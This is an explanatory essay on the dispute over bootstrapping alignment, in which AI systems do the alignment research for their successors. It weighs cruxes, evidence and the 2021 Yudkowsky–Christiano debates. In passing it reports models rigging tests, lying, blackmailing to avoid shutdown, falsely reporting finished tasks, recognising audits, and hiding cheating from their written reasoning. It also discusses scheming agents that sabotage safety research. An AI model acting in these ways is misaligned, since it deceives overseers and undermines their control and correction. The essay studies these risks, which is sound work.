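# Why alignment researchers disagree about bootstrapping, and what could resolve it

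## What bootstrapping means and what counts as a crux

AI alignment is the effort to make an AI system's aims and behaviour match what its developers and users intend, even where they cannot check its work. Developers now do much of this by having people rate a system's answers and training it to give answers that rate well. That depends on raters who can tell a good answer from a bad one. A superintelligence, an AI far more capable than any human, would often produce work that no person could judge, and nobody yet knows how to align one.

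Bootstrapping is a proposal for aligning superintelligence in steps. People would first align an AI about as capable as a human researcher, whose work they can still follow. That AI would do much of the research needed to align a somewhat more capable successor, which would help align the next one, and so on up to superintelligence. Optimists among alignment researchers think this would probably work, and pessimists think it probably would not.

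### The loop

In *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) at the UK government's AI Security Institute describe the loop in detail in order to criticise it. In their description, many copies of Agent N, the current generation of AI, work alongside human researchers on methods for aligning Agent N+1, its more capable successor. They write code, run experiments, design tests for bad behaviour and try to provoke it. The resulting evidence goes into a safety assessment, an estimate of the probability that Agent N+1 is not scheming (covertly and strategically pursuing a hidden objective). If the estimate is high enough, the developer deploys Agent N+1, which then helps study Agent N+2.

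In the early rounds of bootstrapping, humans choose the research questions, decide what the results mean and put together the safety assessment. In later rounds, the agents propose new lines of research, invent the measures of success and increasingly write the assessment too. By then they are automated alignment researchers, agents that need little human direction, and the humans are more like a funding body reading reports from its grantees.

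The first agent in the chain must be trustworthy, because if Agent 0 is scheming, everything built on its research is suspect. Each step must also be small enough that Agent N and its human colleagues can do the research required to align Agent N+1. Bowkis and colleagues add that when Agent N+1 will itself do alignment research, the assessment must also estimate whether anyone will be able to judge that research well enough to assess Agent N+2. An agent could fail this part of the assessment even if it has no hidden objective.

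Small risks at each step can add up. If ten steps each had an independent 95% chance of success, the whole chain would have about a 60% chance. Real steps would not be independent, though. A well-aligned and more able researcher makes the next step easier, while a flawed one passes its flaws on.

### Where the plan comes from

Jan Leike, who then led alignment research at OpenAI, set out the idea in *A minimal viable product for alignment* (2022). In start-ups, a minimal viable product is the simplest version of a product that is already useful. Leike reasoned that humans might never fully solve alignment by themselves, but might build an AI aligned well enough to help them solve it. He expected people to find it easier to recognise a good alignment idea than to invent one, so a model that produced a hundred ideas, or a million, would be useful even if most were poor. He also saw a drawback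 in that a system able to do alignment research could probably speed up other AI research too.

A year later, OpenAI's *Introducing Superalignment* (2023) announced a team to pursue this idea, led by Leike and the company's chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever, and promised it 20% of the computing power OpenAI had secured so far. The team was to build a "roughly human-level automated alignment researcher", run it on a vast scale, and solve the core technical problems of aligning superintelligence within four years. In AXRP's *Superalignment with Jan Leike* (2023), a podcast interview from the same month, the host summarized the plan as building a trustworthy AI researcher and then using it to solve the rest of the problem.

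Leike has since moved to Anthropic, and other developers' plans now contain a version of the idea. At Google DeepMind, Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025), in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, expect that AI will eventually have to do the vast majority of the intellectual work in AI safety, because human researchers could not otherwise keep pace. They are less enthusiastic than OpenAI was, wanting automation to accelerate alignment research but not making it the primary aim. Anthropic wrote in 2026 that once its model Claude does alignment research better than the best humans, the company might want Claude to align its stronger successors directly. Its researchers have already tried a small version of this. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026), Claude Sonnet 5 worked on the alignment of an early version of a stronger model, Claude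 Opus 4.8.

### What the two sides share

Most optimists about bootstrapping think that superintelligence could be dangerous. OpenAI warned in its Superalignment announcement that superintelligence could lead to human extinction. Leike, in *Alignment is not solved* (2026), argues that a human-level automated researcher is now in sight but concedes that aligning a superintelligence remains unsolved. The pessimists mostly share this fear but doubt that bootstrapping will solve the problem. Bowkis and colleagues, for instance, expect honest research agents to make errors that nobody notices.

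A person's view of bootstrapping is therefore a poor guide to their view of AI risk as a whole. Someone who expects superintelligence to be several lifetimes away may put the chance of an AI catastrophe this century at 2% and still think that bootstrapping would fail if anyone tried it. Someone else may be optimistic about the method but put the risk at 30%, because they expect companies to use their automated researchers to make AI more capable and to leave too few for alignment.

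This matters because the larger studies of disagreement about AI have mostly been about the overall risk. They can show how experts respond to arguments and which methods of bringing opponents together are worth copying, but we can only infer by analogy that the same experts would behave the same way over bootstrapping.

### Credences and cruxes

A credence is the probability a person gives to a claim. Credences make it easier to describe how much people disagree. Two researchers at 45% and 55% differ much less than two at 5% and 95%, even though in both pairs one thinks the claim is more likely true than false and the other thinks the opposite.

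A crux is a question whose answer would substantially change a person's credence in the disputed claim. For someone at 70%, a question whose answer would move them to 30% is a crux, but one that would move them only to 68% is not. The Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR), which runs workshops on reasoning, did much to popularise the term and teaches a technique called double crux. Its example is an argument about whether schoolchildren should wear uniforms. One person supports uniforms because they think uniforms make it harder for rich and poor pupils to judge each other by their clothes. The other thinks this is wishful thinking. If the first would drop their support on learning that uniforms have no such effect, and the second would start supporting uniforms on learning that they do, the two have found a shared crux. They now agree that finding out whether uniforms have this effect would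 settle their disagreement, and they can investigate it.

In CFAR's version, a crux is a smaller question whose answer decides the larger one. Few questions about bootstrapping are that decisive, so it is more useful to call a question a shared crux if its answer would substantially change both sides' views. In 2023, forecasters who disagreed about AI risk quantified this with two measures, the value of information and the value of discrimination.

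A question can be a crux for one person and not for another. Suppose researchers could show beyond doubt that today's research agents are not scheming. A pessimist who fears sabotage would have to reconsider, but one who fears honest mistakes would hardly change their mind, because they had already assumed the agents weren't scheming. A better candidate for a shared crux is whether people can reliably recognise good alignment research that they could not have produced themselves. Leike's 2022 case relies on people being able to do this, while the critique by Bowkis and colleagues relies on their being unable to, at least for the hardest and most important judgements.

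Sometimes no single question is a crux. CFAR mentions people who hold something like eight reasons for a view, any five of which would be enough. A pessimist of this kind can concede an argument and reasonably remain a pessimist.

### Why nobody can expect to be persuaded

Evidence can change a credence, but a coherent person cannot know beforehand in which direction it will do so on average. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI and reasoning who is also a prominent pessimist about alignment, named this rule in *Conservation of Expected Evidence* (2007). Probability theorists know it as the law of total expectation. For a claim H and a test that may or may not produce the result E, it reads:

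P(H) = P(H | E) × P(E) + P(H | not E) × P(not E)

The left side is the present credence. The right side is the average of the two possible later credences, each weighted by the probability of reaching it.

Suppose a researcher thinks bootstrapping has a 50% chance of working. In an upcoming experiment, one model will try to align a slightly stronger one. The researcher gives the experiment a 90% chance of success if bootstrapping would work and a 60% chance if it would not, since an early step could go well even in a programme that would eventually fail. The overall probability of success is therefore 75%. By Bayes' rule, success would raise the researcher's credence in bootstrapping to 60%, and failure would lower it to 20%. The expected credence after the experiment is still 50% (0.75 × 60% + 0.25 × 20%), because success is more likely than failure but would change the credence less.

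An optimist and a pessimist who read the experiment in the same way but start from different credences would respond as follows.

| | Credence now | Chance they give to success | Credence after success | Credence after failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Optimist | 80% | 84% | 86% | 50% |
| Undecided researcher | 50% | 75% | 60% | 20% |
| Pessimist | 20% | 66% | 27% | 6% |

All three expect the experiment to succeed, so the pessimist can reasonably change their view only a little when it does. A success therefore barely narrows the gap between the optimist and the pessimist, while a failure would cut it from 60 percentage points to 44.

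The rule does allow each person to expect the other's credence to move in a particular direction. Using their own odds of success, the optimist should expect the pessimist's credence to rise from 20% to about 24% on average, and the pessimist should expect the optimist's to fall from 80% to about 74%. *Information Validates the Prior*, a paper in *American Economic Review: Insights*, proves a general version of this result. Under certain conditions, two people with different starting beliefs each expect more informative evidence to bring the other closer to their own view. Both sides can therefore sincerely call for more experiments while each expects the other's view to change more.

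A pessimist who feels sure that the next generation of models will make them more hopeful should already be more hopeful.

### The missing evidence

All of this assumes that informative evidence turns up in time, which may not happen with bootstrapping. The plan can fail openly, when the agents and their human colleagues look for a way to align Agent N+1 and do not find one. That would be a serious setback, but the developer would know about it and could stop. Bowkis and colleagues also describe failures that stay hidden. A scheming agent might sabotage the research, or honest agents might produce a convincing safety assessment containing a mistake that no reviewer catches. In both cases the developer deploys Agent N+1 because it sees the same evidence it would have seen if the plan had worked.

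In the earlier example, the experiment was informative because success was more likely if bootstrapping would work (90%) than if it would not (60%). If success were 90% likely in both cases, the undecided researcher would still put the chance that bootstrapping would work at 50% whatever the results, even after a run of successes.

Most sciences can recover from mistakes of this sort. Nineteenth-century physicists widely believed that light waves travelled through a substance called the aether. The Michelson-Morley experiment of 1887 and Einstein's 1905 theory of special relativity led physicists to abandon the idea, and nobody was harmed in the meantime. In alignment, researchers might discover the mistake only by observing a misaligned AI that is already at large, and by then correction may be impossible.

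Shah and colleagues use the term "evidence dilemma" for the problem of having to take precautions before there is clear evidence of harm. With most technologies, they would watch for problems and fix them as they appear, but they reject this approach for harms that could affect all of humanity. Their precedent is the Manhattan Project, whose physicists worried that a nuclear explosion might ignite the atmosphere and had to rule this out by calculation, but no comparable calculation exists for alignment.

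Shah and colleagues rely instead on continuity. They assume that AI capabilities will not leap far ahead of the computing power and research effort that go into them, so developers can try each method on slightly stronger systems and discover faulty assumptions along the way. This is a good reason to expect developers to learn from early experiments, but a weaker reason to expect them to learn enough, because failures could become steadily harder to see even if capabilities grow smoothly. As Bowkis and colleagues point out, researchers can currently test their methods reliably only on models weaker than humans, and the misbehaviour of such models is often easy to catch.

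The most decisive question is whether a superintelligence aligned by bootstrapping would really be aligned, but it can't guide action because the answer comes after deployment. When nobody can check a crux, CFAR advises looking for a more concrete one behind it, and repeating this until the two sides reach something they can research or test. In this dispute, the testable questions are about today's models, so an optimist and a pessimist might agree on a test's result and still disagree about what it implies for a superintelligence.

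There is also little time to find better questions. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap*, updated in October 2026, says it is plausible that the company's systems could fully automate or dramatically accelerate the work of large, top-tier research teams, including AI research teams, as soon as early 2027.

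## The arguments for and against bootstrapping

Optimists and pessimists disagree on five points: whether AI becomes useful for alignment research before it becomes dangerous, whether people can check the research, whether errors accumulate or get corrected, whether there is enough time, and whether companies will spend their AI labour on alignment. Bootstrapping needs all five to go well. If each has an independent 80% chance of going well, the whole plan has about a 33% chance, so someone can be fairly hopeful about every point and still doubt the plan.

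### Whether AI becomes useful before it becomes dangerous

In *Alignment is not solved*, Leike's goal is a model that is as good at alignment research as he and his colleagues are, and that they trust more than themselves to do it well. On his view, nobody would then have to align a superintelligence directly. Alignment researchers could still follow the model's work, since it would be in their own field. And if humans can work out how to align a superintelligence, he argues, a model with human-level research ability can too.

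He thinks such a researcher is close. At the start of 2025 his colleagues at Anthropic wrote most of their research code by hand, and a year later Claude wrote almost all of it. Claude also ran standard experiments mostly by itself, read most of the transcripts, and passed the alignment team's interview on coming up with research ideas.

Leike had been optimistic since 2022, but he grew nervous in 2025. Developers were greatly expanding reinforcement learning, which has a model attempt tasks and strengthens whatever behavior earns a reward. Some theorists had warned that this could produce models with hidden aims of their own, and several early results looked worrying. Claude Sonnet 3.7 rigged the tests on its own code, OpenAI's o3 often lied, and most models of the time would blackmail people to prevent their own shutdown. Leike wrote an internal memo about these concerns, which by his own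 account has held up poorly.

Automated audits changed Leike's mind. In each audit, one AI agent receives a scenario, such as a shopping assistant on the dark web, and tries to get the model under test to misbehave. Another model then judges the transcript. Claude Sonnet 4.5, released in September 2025, did much better than the models Anthropic had released in May, and Opus 4.5 did better again in November. OpenAI's and Google's models improved at around the same time. Leike's main conclusion is that simple remedies work. His colleagues added some examples and exercises to the training, and from Sonnet 4.5 onwards the kind of misbehaviour that includes blackmail fell to essentially zero.

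The models may only have learned to recognise an audit. Anthropic found that one set of training data had made Opus 4.5 suspicious of tests. After Anthropic removed the data, the model was less suspicious and behaved better. Leike therefore thinks that test recognition explains little of the improvement, at least in Anthropic's models, though he calls the audits very imperfect. The audits are also weaker evidence about honesty in research than about blackmail. Bowkis and colleagues cite tests from spring 2026 in which Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat 45% of the time on impossible coding tasks, and GPT-5.5 falsely reported having finished such a task in 29% of samples.

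The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, in *AI for AI safety* (2025), states the optimists' hope more generally. His safety range is the range of AI capability that people can handle without losing control. Within that range there may be a "sweet spot", where the most capable AI could transform safety work but could not disempower humanity, given the precautions people have taken. Carlsmith sees a case for saving any slowdown in AI development for this period, because AI could then put the extra time to use. He isn't sure that the sweet spot exists, because AI might become able to overpower people before it can help them much. Progress might also be so fast that developers pass through the sweet spot before they can do anything useful.

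In a companion essay, *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (2025), he argues that an AI able to take control could probably also do alignment research as well as the best human experts. If so, someone will probably have an AI capable enough to do this research for at least a while before any disaster. Most of the essay is about the separate problem of getting the AI to do the work honestly and safely.

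Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who lead the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), think an AI able to solve alignment would already be too dangerous to use. Yudkowsky argued in 2022 that no AI is both weak enough to be safe by default and strong enough to stop everyone else from building a dangerous one. He reasoned that people who can't solve the problem now would be relying on a system that can do what they couldn't work out themselves. Chapter 11 of the pair's 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues that a human-level AI could not solve alignment either, and would admit this if it were honest. It says the task would take an AI that surpasses humanity's geniuses, and that nobody should build or trust such an AI before solving alignment.

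They object less to a modest version of the plan, in which AI only helps people understand what is going on inside other AIs. They agree that a relatively unintelligent AI could do that, but add that this understanding would not by itself align anything. They compare it to physicists learning what happens inside an atom and still having no design for a safe nuclear reactor. *IABIED paradigm confusion and overconfidence*, a critical review of the book, quotes this passage at length and calls the analogy misleading because it rests on probably mistaken beliefs about which innovations safety needs.

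Leike argues that a human-level researcher can align a superintelligence if humans can. MIRI's leaders doubt that humans can, at least at their present level of cognitive ability. Carlsmith quotes their position from early 2024 that humanity should not attempt alignment now and should first find ways to make people smarter. Yet Yudkowsky wrote in 2022 that ordinary human science could solve the problem, given a hundred years and unlimited retries. Automated researchers might do a hundred years of thinking in a few months, but they could not provide the unlimited retries.

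*If anyone builds it, everyone will plausibly be fine*, an optimist's reply to the book, rejects the demand for genius. It treats an AI takeover as plausible, but argues that agents people could trust with year-long machine-learning projects would be enough, because no system would ever have to align one vastly smarter than itself. In a 2024 passage that Carlsmith quotes, Connor Leahy and colleagues had already called plans of this kind an "ordering error". They argued that people must align an AI before they can safely use its help, and that nobody proposing such a plan explains how to do that.

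The value of Leike's evidence from 2025 depends on which side is right about how capable the AI must be. If a year of competent experiments is enough, the good behaviour of models that can nearly do such experiments is very encouraging. If the job requires abilities beyond those of any human researcher, that good behaviour is evidence only about systems less capable than the ones needed.

### Whether people can check the research

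Leike wants to score research wherever he can. For several kinds of alignment research, the score is performance gap recovered, or PGR. Suppose a weak model scores 60% on a test, and a strong model would score 80% if it learned from correct answers. If the strong model learns from the weak model's answers instead and still scores 75%, the training method has recovered three-quarters of the gap. Automated audits provide a score for the alignment of finished models, and attacks by other AIs provide one for the safeguards meant to contain those models. For other research, Leike would write marking criteria, let AI agents optimise against them, and tighten the criteria until they were hard to cheat. Anthropic adopted the idea of working towards a score in its 2026 experiments with automated researchers.

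Leike concedes that scores don't measure the hardest work. Research tasks range from crisp ones, with clear criteria for success, to fuzzy ones, where experts may disagree about the result. His team spent a good part of 2025 trying to supervise hard fuzzy tasks and made little progress. They don't really know why, but their best guess is that reasoning doesn't help with the fuzzy tasks for which they have correct answers, so their techniques had nothing to improve. Leike acknowledges that automated alignment research is itself a hard fuzzy task.

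He suggests some ways around this. Developers could collect examples of good research taste and train models on them. Agents could try a great many ideas, most of them dull, and pass on only the interesting results after replicating them several times. He also says decisions that depend on taste take up only a small part of his team's time. That last point is only partly reassuring, because a decision that takes an afternoon, such as whether a model is safe to release, can matter more than a year of coding.

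Carlsmith thinks that how easy research is to check depends on what the reviewer can use to judge it. Sometimes the reviewer can look at whether a particular number has gone up. Ordinary science often has no such number, but experiments and mathematical proof still weed out bad ideas, and scientists have a fairly good record of reaching agreement. He thinks much alignment research is like ordinary science in this respect. One of his examples is the 2025 discovery that training a model to write insecure code can make it misaligned in other ways. Other researchers can repeat such an experiment and test rival explanations of it quickly, because the work is done on computers.

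Carlsmith uses the term "conceptual research" for work that nobody can test by experiment or proof when they have to judge it. Reviewers can only think about it and argue. Philosophy and forecasting the distant future are examples, and people have a much weaker record in both than in fields where they can test their claims. Relativity does not count as conceptual research, however deep its concepts, because it made predictions that others could check. In alignment, conceptual research includes describing new ways in which AI could go wrong, choosing an overall strategy, and building the case that a given system is safe.

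Even so, he is cautiously optimistic. He doubts that building a trustworthy human-level researcher requires major conceptual advances, and he would use automated experiments to find better ways of judging the rest. For instance, researchers could keep recent results in string theory out of a model's training data, then test whether physicists from other fields can reach those results with the model's help. They could also plant subtle mistakes in philosophical arguments and test which methods help readers catch them.

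Work of human quality may be harder to check when an AI has produced it. People reading a colleague's paper usually know that the colleague was trying to get it right, so they have less to check. Carlsmith compares this to a detective who believes Bob's alibi partly because Bob could hardly have invented so much detail. A superintelligent Bob could have, so the same alibi would be much weaker evidence.

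Yudkowsky thinks the usual way of training AI fails at this point. It can turn people's ability to recognise a solution into an AI that produces solutions, but only if people can recognise one. He has asked optimists to imagine the grant-maker Open Philanthropy in 2020, convinced that human-level AI would arrive around 2050. In this example, it holds essay contests to find its mistakes but always gives the prize to somebody reassuring. He asks how an AI trained on Open Philanthropy's own judgements would ever come to report that the 2050 forecast was groundless.

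Bowkis and colleagues examine what would happen if developers went ahead anyway. They borrow the distinction between crisp and fuzzy tasks from Leike and thank him for comments, so their critique doesn't come from a rival camp. They focus on safety assessments that look convincing but are wrong, rather than on sabotage or open failure. A sound assessment has to be calibrated, so that if developers gave each of a hundred models a 1% chance of scheming, about one would be a schemer.

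Producing such an assessment involves hard-to-supervise tasks, on which human judgement of the result is systematically flawed. These are harder to check than fuzzy tasks, such as deciding whether a photograph contains a bus, which people get right even though nobody can write down the exact rule. Working out what a measurement means for alignment is hard to supervise. Researchers can't safely offer a powerful AI the chance to cause a disaster and see whether it accepts, so they measure something else, such as its honesty in a test or the behaviour of a weaker model that they have deliberately made misaligned. They then have to judge how much they can infer from this about the AI they care about.

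Adding up evidence is another hard-to-supervise task, because a set of papers might be word for word the same whether their findings are independent or share a flaw. Suppose six findings each favour safety by 3 to 1, meaning that each result was three times as likely if the new model is not scheming as if it is. If the findings are independent, a reviewer can multiply the odds to get 3⁶, or 729 to 1. Starting from even odds, that leaves a 0.14% chance of scheming. If instead they all share one flaw, so that anything that misled the first study would have misled the other five, the last five add nothing. The odds are then only 3 to 1, and the chance of scheming is 25%.

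The flaw matters even if the reviewer isn't sure it exists. Suppose each study had a 90% chance of a reassuring result if the model is safe and a 30% chance if it is scheming. If there is a 10% chance that the flaw makes all six studies give the same result, the combined odds that the model is safe drop from 729 to 1 to about 19 to 1, which leaves a 5% chance of scheming. Many reviewers would have left this possibility out of the calculation and greatly overestimated the evidence.

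In an example from Bowkis and colleagues, ten papers all assume the same theory of how models come to behave as they do. Such shared assumptions may be hard to find, and the connections between papers can change without warning. If a new model learned to interfere with its own training, every study that had ruled this out would fail at the same time. A developer could ask an agent to pick the few papers that matter most, but would then have to trust the agent's choice.

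Human researchers face all these difficulties too, but Bowkis and colleagues offer five reasons why errors would be harder to spot in research by AI. Training for human approval removes the mistakes that people notice and leaves the rest. An agent that used to make 90 obvious mistakes and 10 subtle ones might now make only the subtle ones, and its reviewers would think it flawless. Agents also make mistakes that people would rarely make, such as saving a test for scheming in a file called scheming_test.py, where the model under test could see the name. Copies of one model share their weights and training data, so they may repeat a mistake across a whole field, which separate human groups would be less likely to do. Agents could also produce so many papers that reviewers would have to hurry and would struggle to trace how the papers depend on one another. Finally, the right way to align a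 superintelligence might rest on arguments that no human can follow, so no human could check such arguments for mistakes.

All of this can happen even if the agent has no hidden aim. If it learns from people whose judgement is flawed, and its reviewers share those flaws, the developer could deploy a misaligned successor in good faith.

Bowkis and colleagues do not estimate how likely this is. They claim that AI research could contain more errors than comparable human research even after human review, and an optimist can accept that and still think the difference is small. They see two possible remedies, both unfinished. Developers could train agents on easier tasks and rely on the skill carrying over to harder ones, though this is difficult to confirm when nobody can grade the harder task. Or they could break a difficult judgement into parts that people can check. In AI debate, for example,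 two AIs argue and a person may need to judge only one decisive step. This suits a chain of deductions, but a safety assessment combines probabilities that depend on one another, and no existing method of this kind recombines them satisfactorily.

### Whether errors accumulate or get corrected

If each generation has a 99% chance of aligning the next, ten handovers in a row will succeed about 90% of the time (0.99 to the tenth power). If the chance is 90%, all ten will succeed about 35% of the time. Nobody could tell these two situations apart by watching one or two handovers, because they would probably succeed either way.

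The multiplication assumes that the steps are independent, but they may succeed or fail for a common reason. Suppose the method is equally likely to be good, with a 99% chance of success at every step, or mediocre, with an 80% chance. The average step then has an 89.5% chance of success. Ten independent steps at that rate would all succeed 33% of the time, but the true figure is 51%, because the method is good half the time and a good method usually succeeds at all ten. Dependence can therefore make a chain of steps more likely to succeed, even though it weakens a body of evidence, as with the six findings.

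The multiplication also assumes that failures are never repaired. Suppose an aligned generation still has a 10% chance of producing a flawed successor, but a flawed generation has a 50% chance of being followed by an aligned one, because people, or older models they still trust, notice the problem and fix it. The tenth successor then has an 83% chance of being aligned, compared with 35% without repair. If the chance of repair is only 5%, the figure is 46%. The estimates with repair are optimistic because they assume that no flawed generation does irreversible harm before the problem is fixed.

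Optimists expect many problems to be fixed along the way. Leike predicts that the automated researcher will emerge through many small improvements to existing models, so developers can adjust their safeguards as they go. This fits his experience in 2025, when his team noticed the misbehaviour and mostly dealt with it within months. *If anyone builds it, everyone will plausibly be fine* adds that the labour available for checking grows along with the systems that need it, because each new generation helps to do the checking. Carlsmith similarly hopes that, in experimental work, better research on how to evaluate AI would make the next round of research more trustworthy.

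Pessimists answer that the worst problems will show up late. One problem on Yudkowsky's 2022 list is that an AI may learn to look more aligned than it is in order to deceive its developers. He argued that if this problem arises about midway among all the problems of superintelligence, roughly half of the others will first appear after it, when the AI can already hide them. Researchers might provoke some of these problems early, in weaker models, but they would have to guess correctly what to provoke. Once a system is powerful enough to kill everyone, its developers have to get alignment right on what he calls the first critical try.

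There is some evidence that a repair can fail without anyone noticing. Carlsmith cites a 2025 study in which Baker and colleagues trained a model not to express bad intentions in its written reasoning. The model kept cheating but stopped writing about it. An optimist can reply that developers should keep some detectors out of training and use them only to compare finished models, so that models have much less opportunity to learn to fool them. That helps, but a developer who discards enough models will eventually keep one that passes by luck.

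Bowkis and colleagues point out that some sciences correct themselves better than others. Physics does this well because its hypotheses are easy to test, while psychology does it less well. A field can also become more or less reliable over time. Once research agents invent their own measures of success, a flaw in one would spread to every later study that used that measure as a target.

### Whether there is time

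Finding and correcting errors takes time, and AI will become more capable in the meantime. Carlsmith describes a race between two feedback loops. In the capability loop, AI does the research that makes AI more capable, and the improved AI does it faster. In the safety loop, AI that people can already use safely helps extend the safety range, through alignment research and things like better cybersecurity, so that people can safely use more capable AI. To avoid losing control, people have to keep the frontier inside the safety range, either by extending the range quickly enough or by holding the frontier back.

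A head start in safety doesn't last long if the capability loop is faster. Suppose, using made-up numbers, that the safety range extends to four times the capability of today's best model and doubles every year, while the frontier doubles every six months. The frontier catches up after two years. If the safety range started at eight times the capability of today's best model, the frontier would catch up only one year later.

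There are reasons to expect the capabilities loop to run faster than the alignment loop. Developers can measure a model's abilities and try again the same day, while alignment researchers, as Bowkis and colleagues note, never see whether a powerful model misbehaves once it is deployed, which is what they most want to measure. Carlsmith takes some comfort from the fact that the difficulty of checking work also holds back the automation of capabilities research and of sciences such as biology. Companies will have a strong commercial reason to solve that problem, and alignment researchers could use the solution. He also acknowledges that this might not be enough, because the solution could come when models are already dangerous, and because a company can start again after a failed training run but may not be able to after a failed safety assessment.

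Both sides argue from the shortage of time. Carlsmith thinks that if AI speeds up capability research while alignment research has to wait for slow and scarce humans, the result is "a recipe for disaster" unless people hold AI development back for a long time. He doubts that they will manage a long global pause. These concerns are his main reason for wanting to automate alignment research. Leike agrees that time may be short, since AI has already begun to automate AI research. MIRI's leaders conclude instead that a global pause has to come first, because making people smarter would take many years.

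Yudkowsky also doubts that one careful developer could give the rest much more time. He estimated in 2022 that two years after the leading developer gained the ability to destroy the world, five others would have it too. A central question in his 2021 debates with the alignment researcher Paul Christiano was how abruptly that ability would arrive. Carlsmith, who would like to save some of the slowing down for the sweet spot, admits that people have good reason to be sceptical of anyone who races towards danger and promises to stop at the last second.

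### Whether companies will spend the labour on alignment

A company with automated researchers could use them, and the same chips, for either alignment research or product development. Computing time used for alignment would be unavailable for improving its products, and its competitors may not make the same choice. Carlsmith says a developer might build a trustworthy alignment researcher and still fail by giving the work too little time, computing power, money, staff or attention from its leaders. He considers these failures extremely serious and says he has no fancy responses to them. In *AI for AI safety* he adds that the idea of bootstrapping could do harm by giving companies an excuse to push ahead or by making everyone complacent about how much work remains for humans.

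Yudkowsky expects even less effort from people. In a post of 1 April 2022, ostensibly an April Fool's joke, he declared that humanity was not going to solve the alignment problem "or even try very hard" (quoted in Kraus, 2025, *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*). OpenAI's record gives this view some support. The company dissolved its Superalignment team in May 2024, less than a year after promising the team a fifth of its computing power.

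The optimists' best reply is that companies have a commercial incentive to align their models. Customers don't want a model that lies to them or fakes its test results, and the improvements that impressed Leike in 2025 were in commercial products. Carlsmith likewise expects companies to put great effort into making AI do difficult tasks as intended, because so much revenue depends on it. But this incentive is strongest for faults that customers would notice. A hidden flaw in a safety assessment does the company no harm until after the model is released, and the company usually writes the assessment itself and earns money if it is favourable.

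AI labour might also become so plentiful that even a small share of it could do a lot of alignment research. A developer with 100,000 automated researchers could assign 5% of them to alignment and have 5,000, a very large team by today's standards. Meanwhile, the other 95,000 would be advancing AI capabilities. For now the gains are more modest. Leike reports an informal poll from around November 2025 in which alignment managers at Anthropic said they would give up 10–25% of their staff to keep their AI assistants and coding tools.

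Outsiders could check this point more easily than the others, since companies already know how they divide their computing power and could publish the figures.

| Point of dispute | Optimists' answer | Pessimists' answer | Could evidence arrive in time? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is AI useful before it is dangerous? | Yes. A trusted researcher of about human ability is enough. | No. An AI able to solve alignment would be too dangerous to trust. | Partly. Developers can see how useful today's models are, but not how capable the first sufficient researcher must be. |
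| Can people check the research? | Mostly. Much of it can have a score or an experimental test, and this helps with the rest. | Not the judgements that decide whether a model is safe. | Partly. Researchers can test methods on problems with known answers, but the step beyond human expertise remains a guess. |
| Do errors accumulate? | No. Small steps let each generation find and fix them. | Yes. The worst ones appear late or stay hidden. | Only for errors that already occur in weaker models. |
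| Is there time? | Perhaps, if AI speeds up alignment research as well and developers slow down when necessary. | No. Capabilities will run ahead without a long pause. | Yes, though possibly too late to act on. |
| Will companies spend the labour on alignment? | Enough of it, because customers want reliable models. | No. Competition will direct it towards capabilities. | Yes, if companies publish how they use their computing power. |

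## The 2021 debates between Yudkowsky, Christiano and Ngo

In late 2021, Yudkowsky spent nearly three months arguing in a chatroom with researchers who were more hopeful than he was. His main opponents were Paul Christiano, who had led alignment work at OpenAI before founding his own research group, and Richard Ngo, who then worked at OpenAI. Others joined in, including Nate Soares, Rohin Shah of DeepMind and Holden Karnofsky of Open Philanthropy. MIRI published the logs almost unedited, readers added comments, and the series ended with an open question session in March 2022.

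Throughout the logs, the participants debated whether AI progress would be smooth or sudden, and whether AI could do useful safety work before it became dangerous. Both sides also wanted to turn their disagreement into bets, but found this very hard.

### Smooth or sudden progress

Christiano had argued for smooth progress in a 2018 essay, *Takeoff Speeds*. "Takeoff" is the period in which AI goes from roughly human ability to something far beyond it. He predicted that the world economy would double over some four-year period before it first doubled within a single year. Doubling in four years takes growth of about 19% a year, compared with the 3–4% that was normal in 2021, so people would have plenty of warning.

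Christiano's main reason for expecting gradual progress was that before anyone builds an extremely powerful AI, somebody will build a slightly weaker one that is already very valuable. He and Yudkowsky debated this live on 14 September. Christiano expected AI to speed up AI research by degrees. It might first make the field twice as fast, then double the pace again after six months, and again three months later. He argued that if some system could turn itself into a superintelligence in a day, an earlier system could have done it in a month, and would have become superintelligent first.

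Yudkowsky expected economic growth to stay at around 5% a year until everyone suddenly died. He agreed that a powerful AI would have weaker predecessors but denied that their effects would be proportionate. He compared this to a nuclear pile, where a chain reaction dies away if each neutron produces 0.999 new ones but keeps growing if each produces 1.001. Chimpanzees, he said, have at least 95% of the human brain's machinery but less than 10% of humanity's effect on the world. Christiano answered that evolution never selected chimpanzees for being useful, whereas developers will select their AI for usefulness at every stage. Yudkowsky also thought that regulation would keep mid-level AI from transforming the economy, however capable it was.

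### Whether there would be time to use the AI

Bootstrapping needs a period when AI can do research and people can still control it. When Christiano and Yudkowsky returned to the subject in the autumn, Christiano asked whether AI that could take over the design of better robots would arrive one hour or two years before AI that could take over the world. He expected years, during which a mediocre AI would greatly accelerate research. If each generation took six months, two years would allow four rounds of bootstrapping, while an hour would allow none. Yudkowsky thought that by the time AI could replace human designers, the world would be about to end or would already have ended.

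Soares, commenting on a session between Ngo and Yudkowsky, suggested that a crux was whether to expect "a longish regime of pre-scary cognition", during which people could study such AI and learn to align it, and so be ready for the scary kind.

Finding out whether AI progress will be sudden or smooth would change the optimists' minds much more than Yudkowsky's, because their plan would fail if progress were sudden, while smooth progress would remove only one of his objections. He was willing to imagine AI doubling the economy over four years before anything worse happened, but wrote that everyone would still die afterwards.

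Ngo raised the possibility of using AI for alignment research more directly. He thought people might save the world with systems that lacked the intelligence or the independence to destroy it. Yudkowsky thought such work was dangerous whatever method the AI used, and compared this to asking for "nonwet water". Shah wrote that the point seemed like a major crux and that he wished the debate had focused on it more. He and Yudkowsky then discussed it in November.

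Yudkowsky asked for a concrete example and said that "AIs helping us with alignment" could mean three very different things. A brilliant AI could hand over the textbook of the future, but an AI powerful enough to do that would kill everyone. A weak AI could safely help with literature reviews, but this would make little difference. Or researchers could train AI to translate the inner workings of neural networks into ordinary language, which is what Shah meant. Yudkowsky had always expected people to try this, but he objected that understanding a system would not align it, as he and Soares later argued in their book. Shah replied that some of his proposals, such as training a system on inputs designed to make it misbehave, would also change the system.

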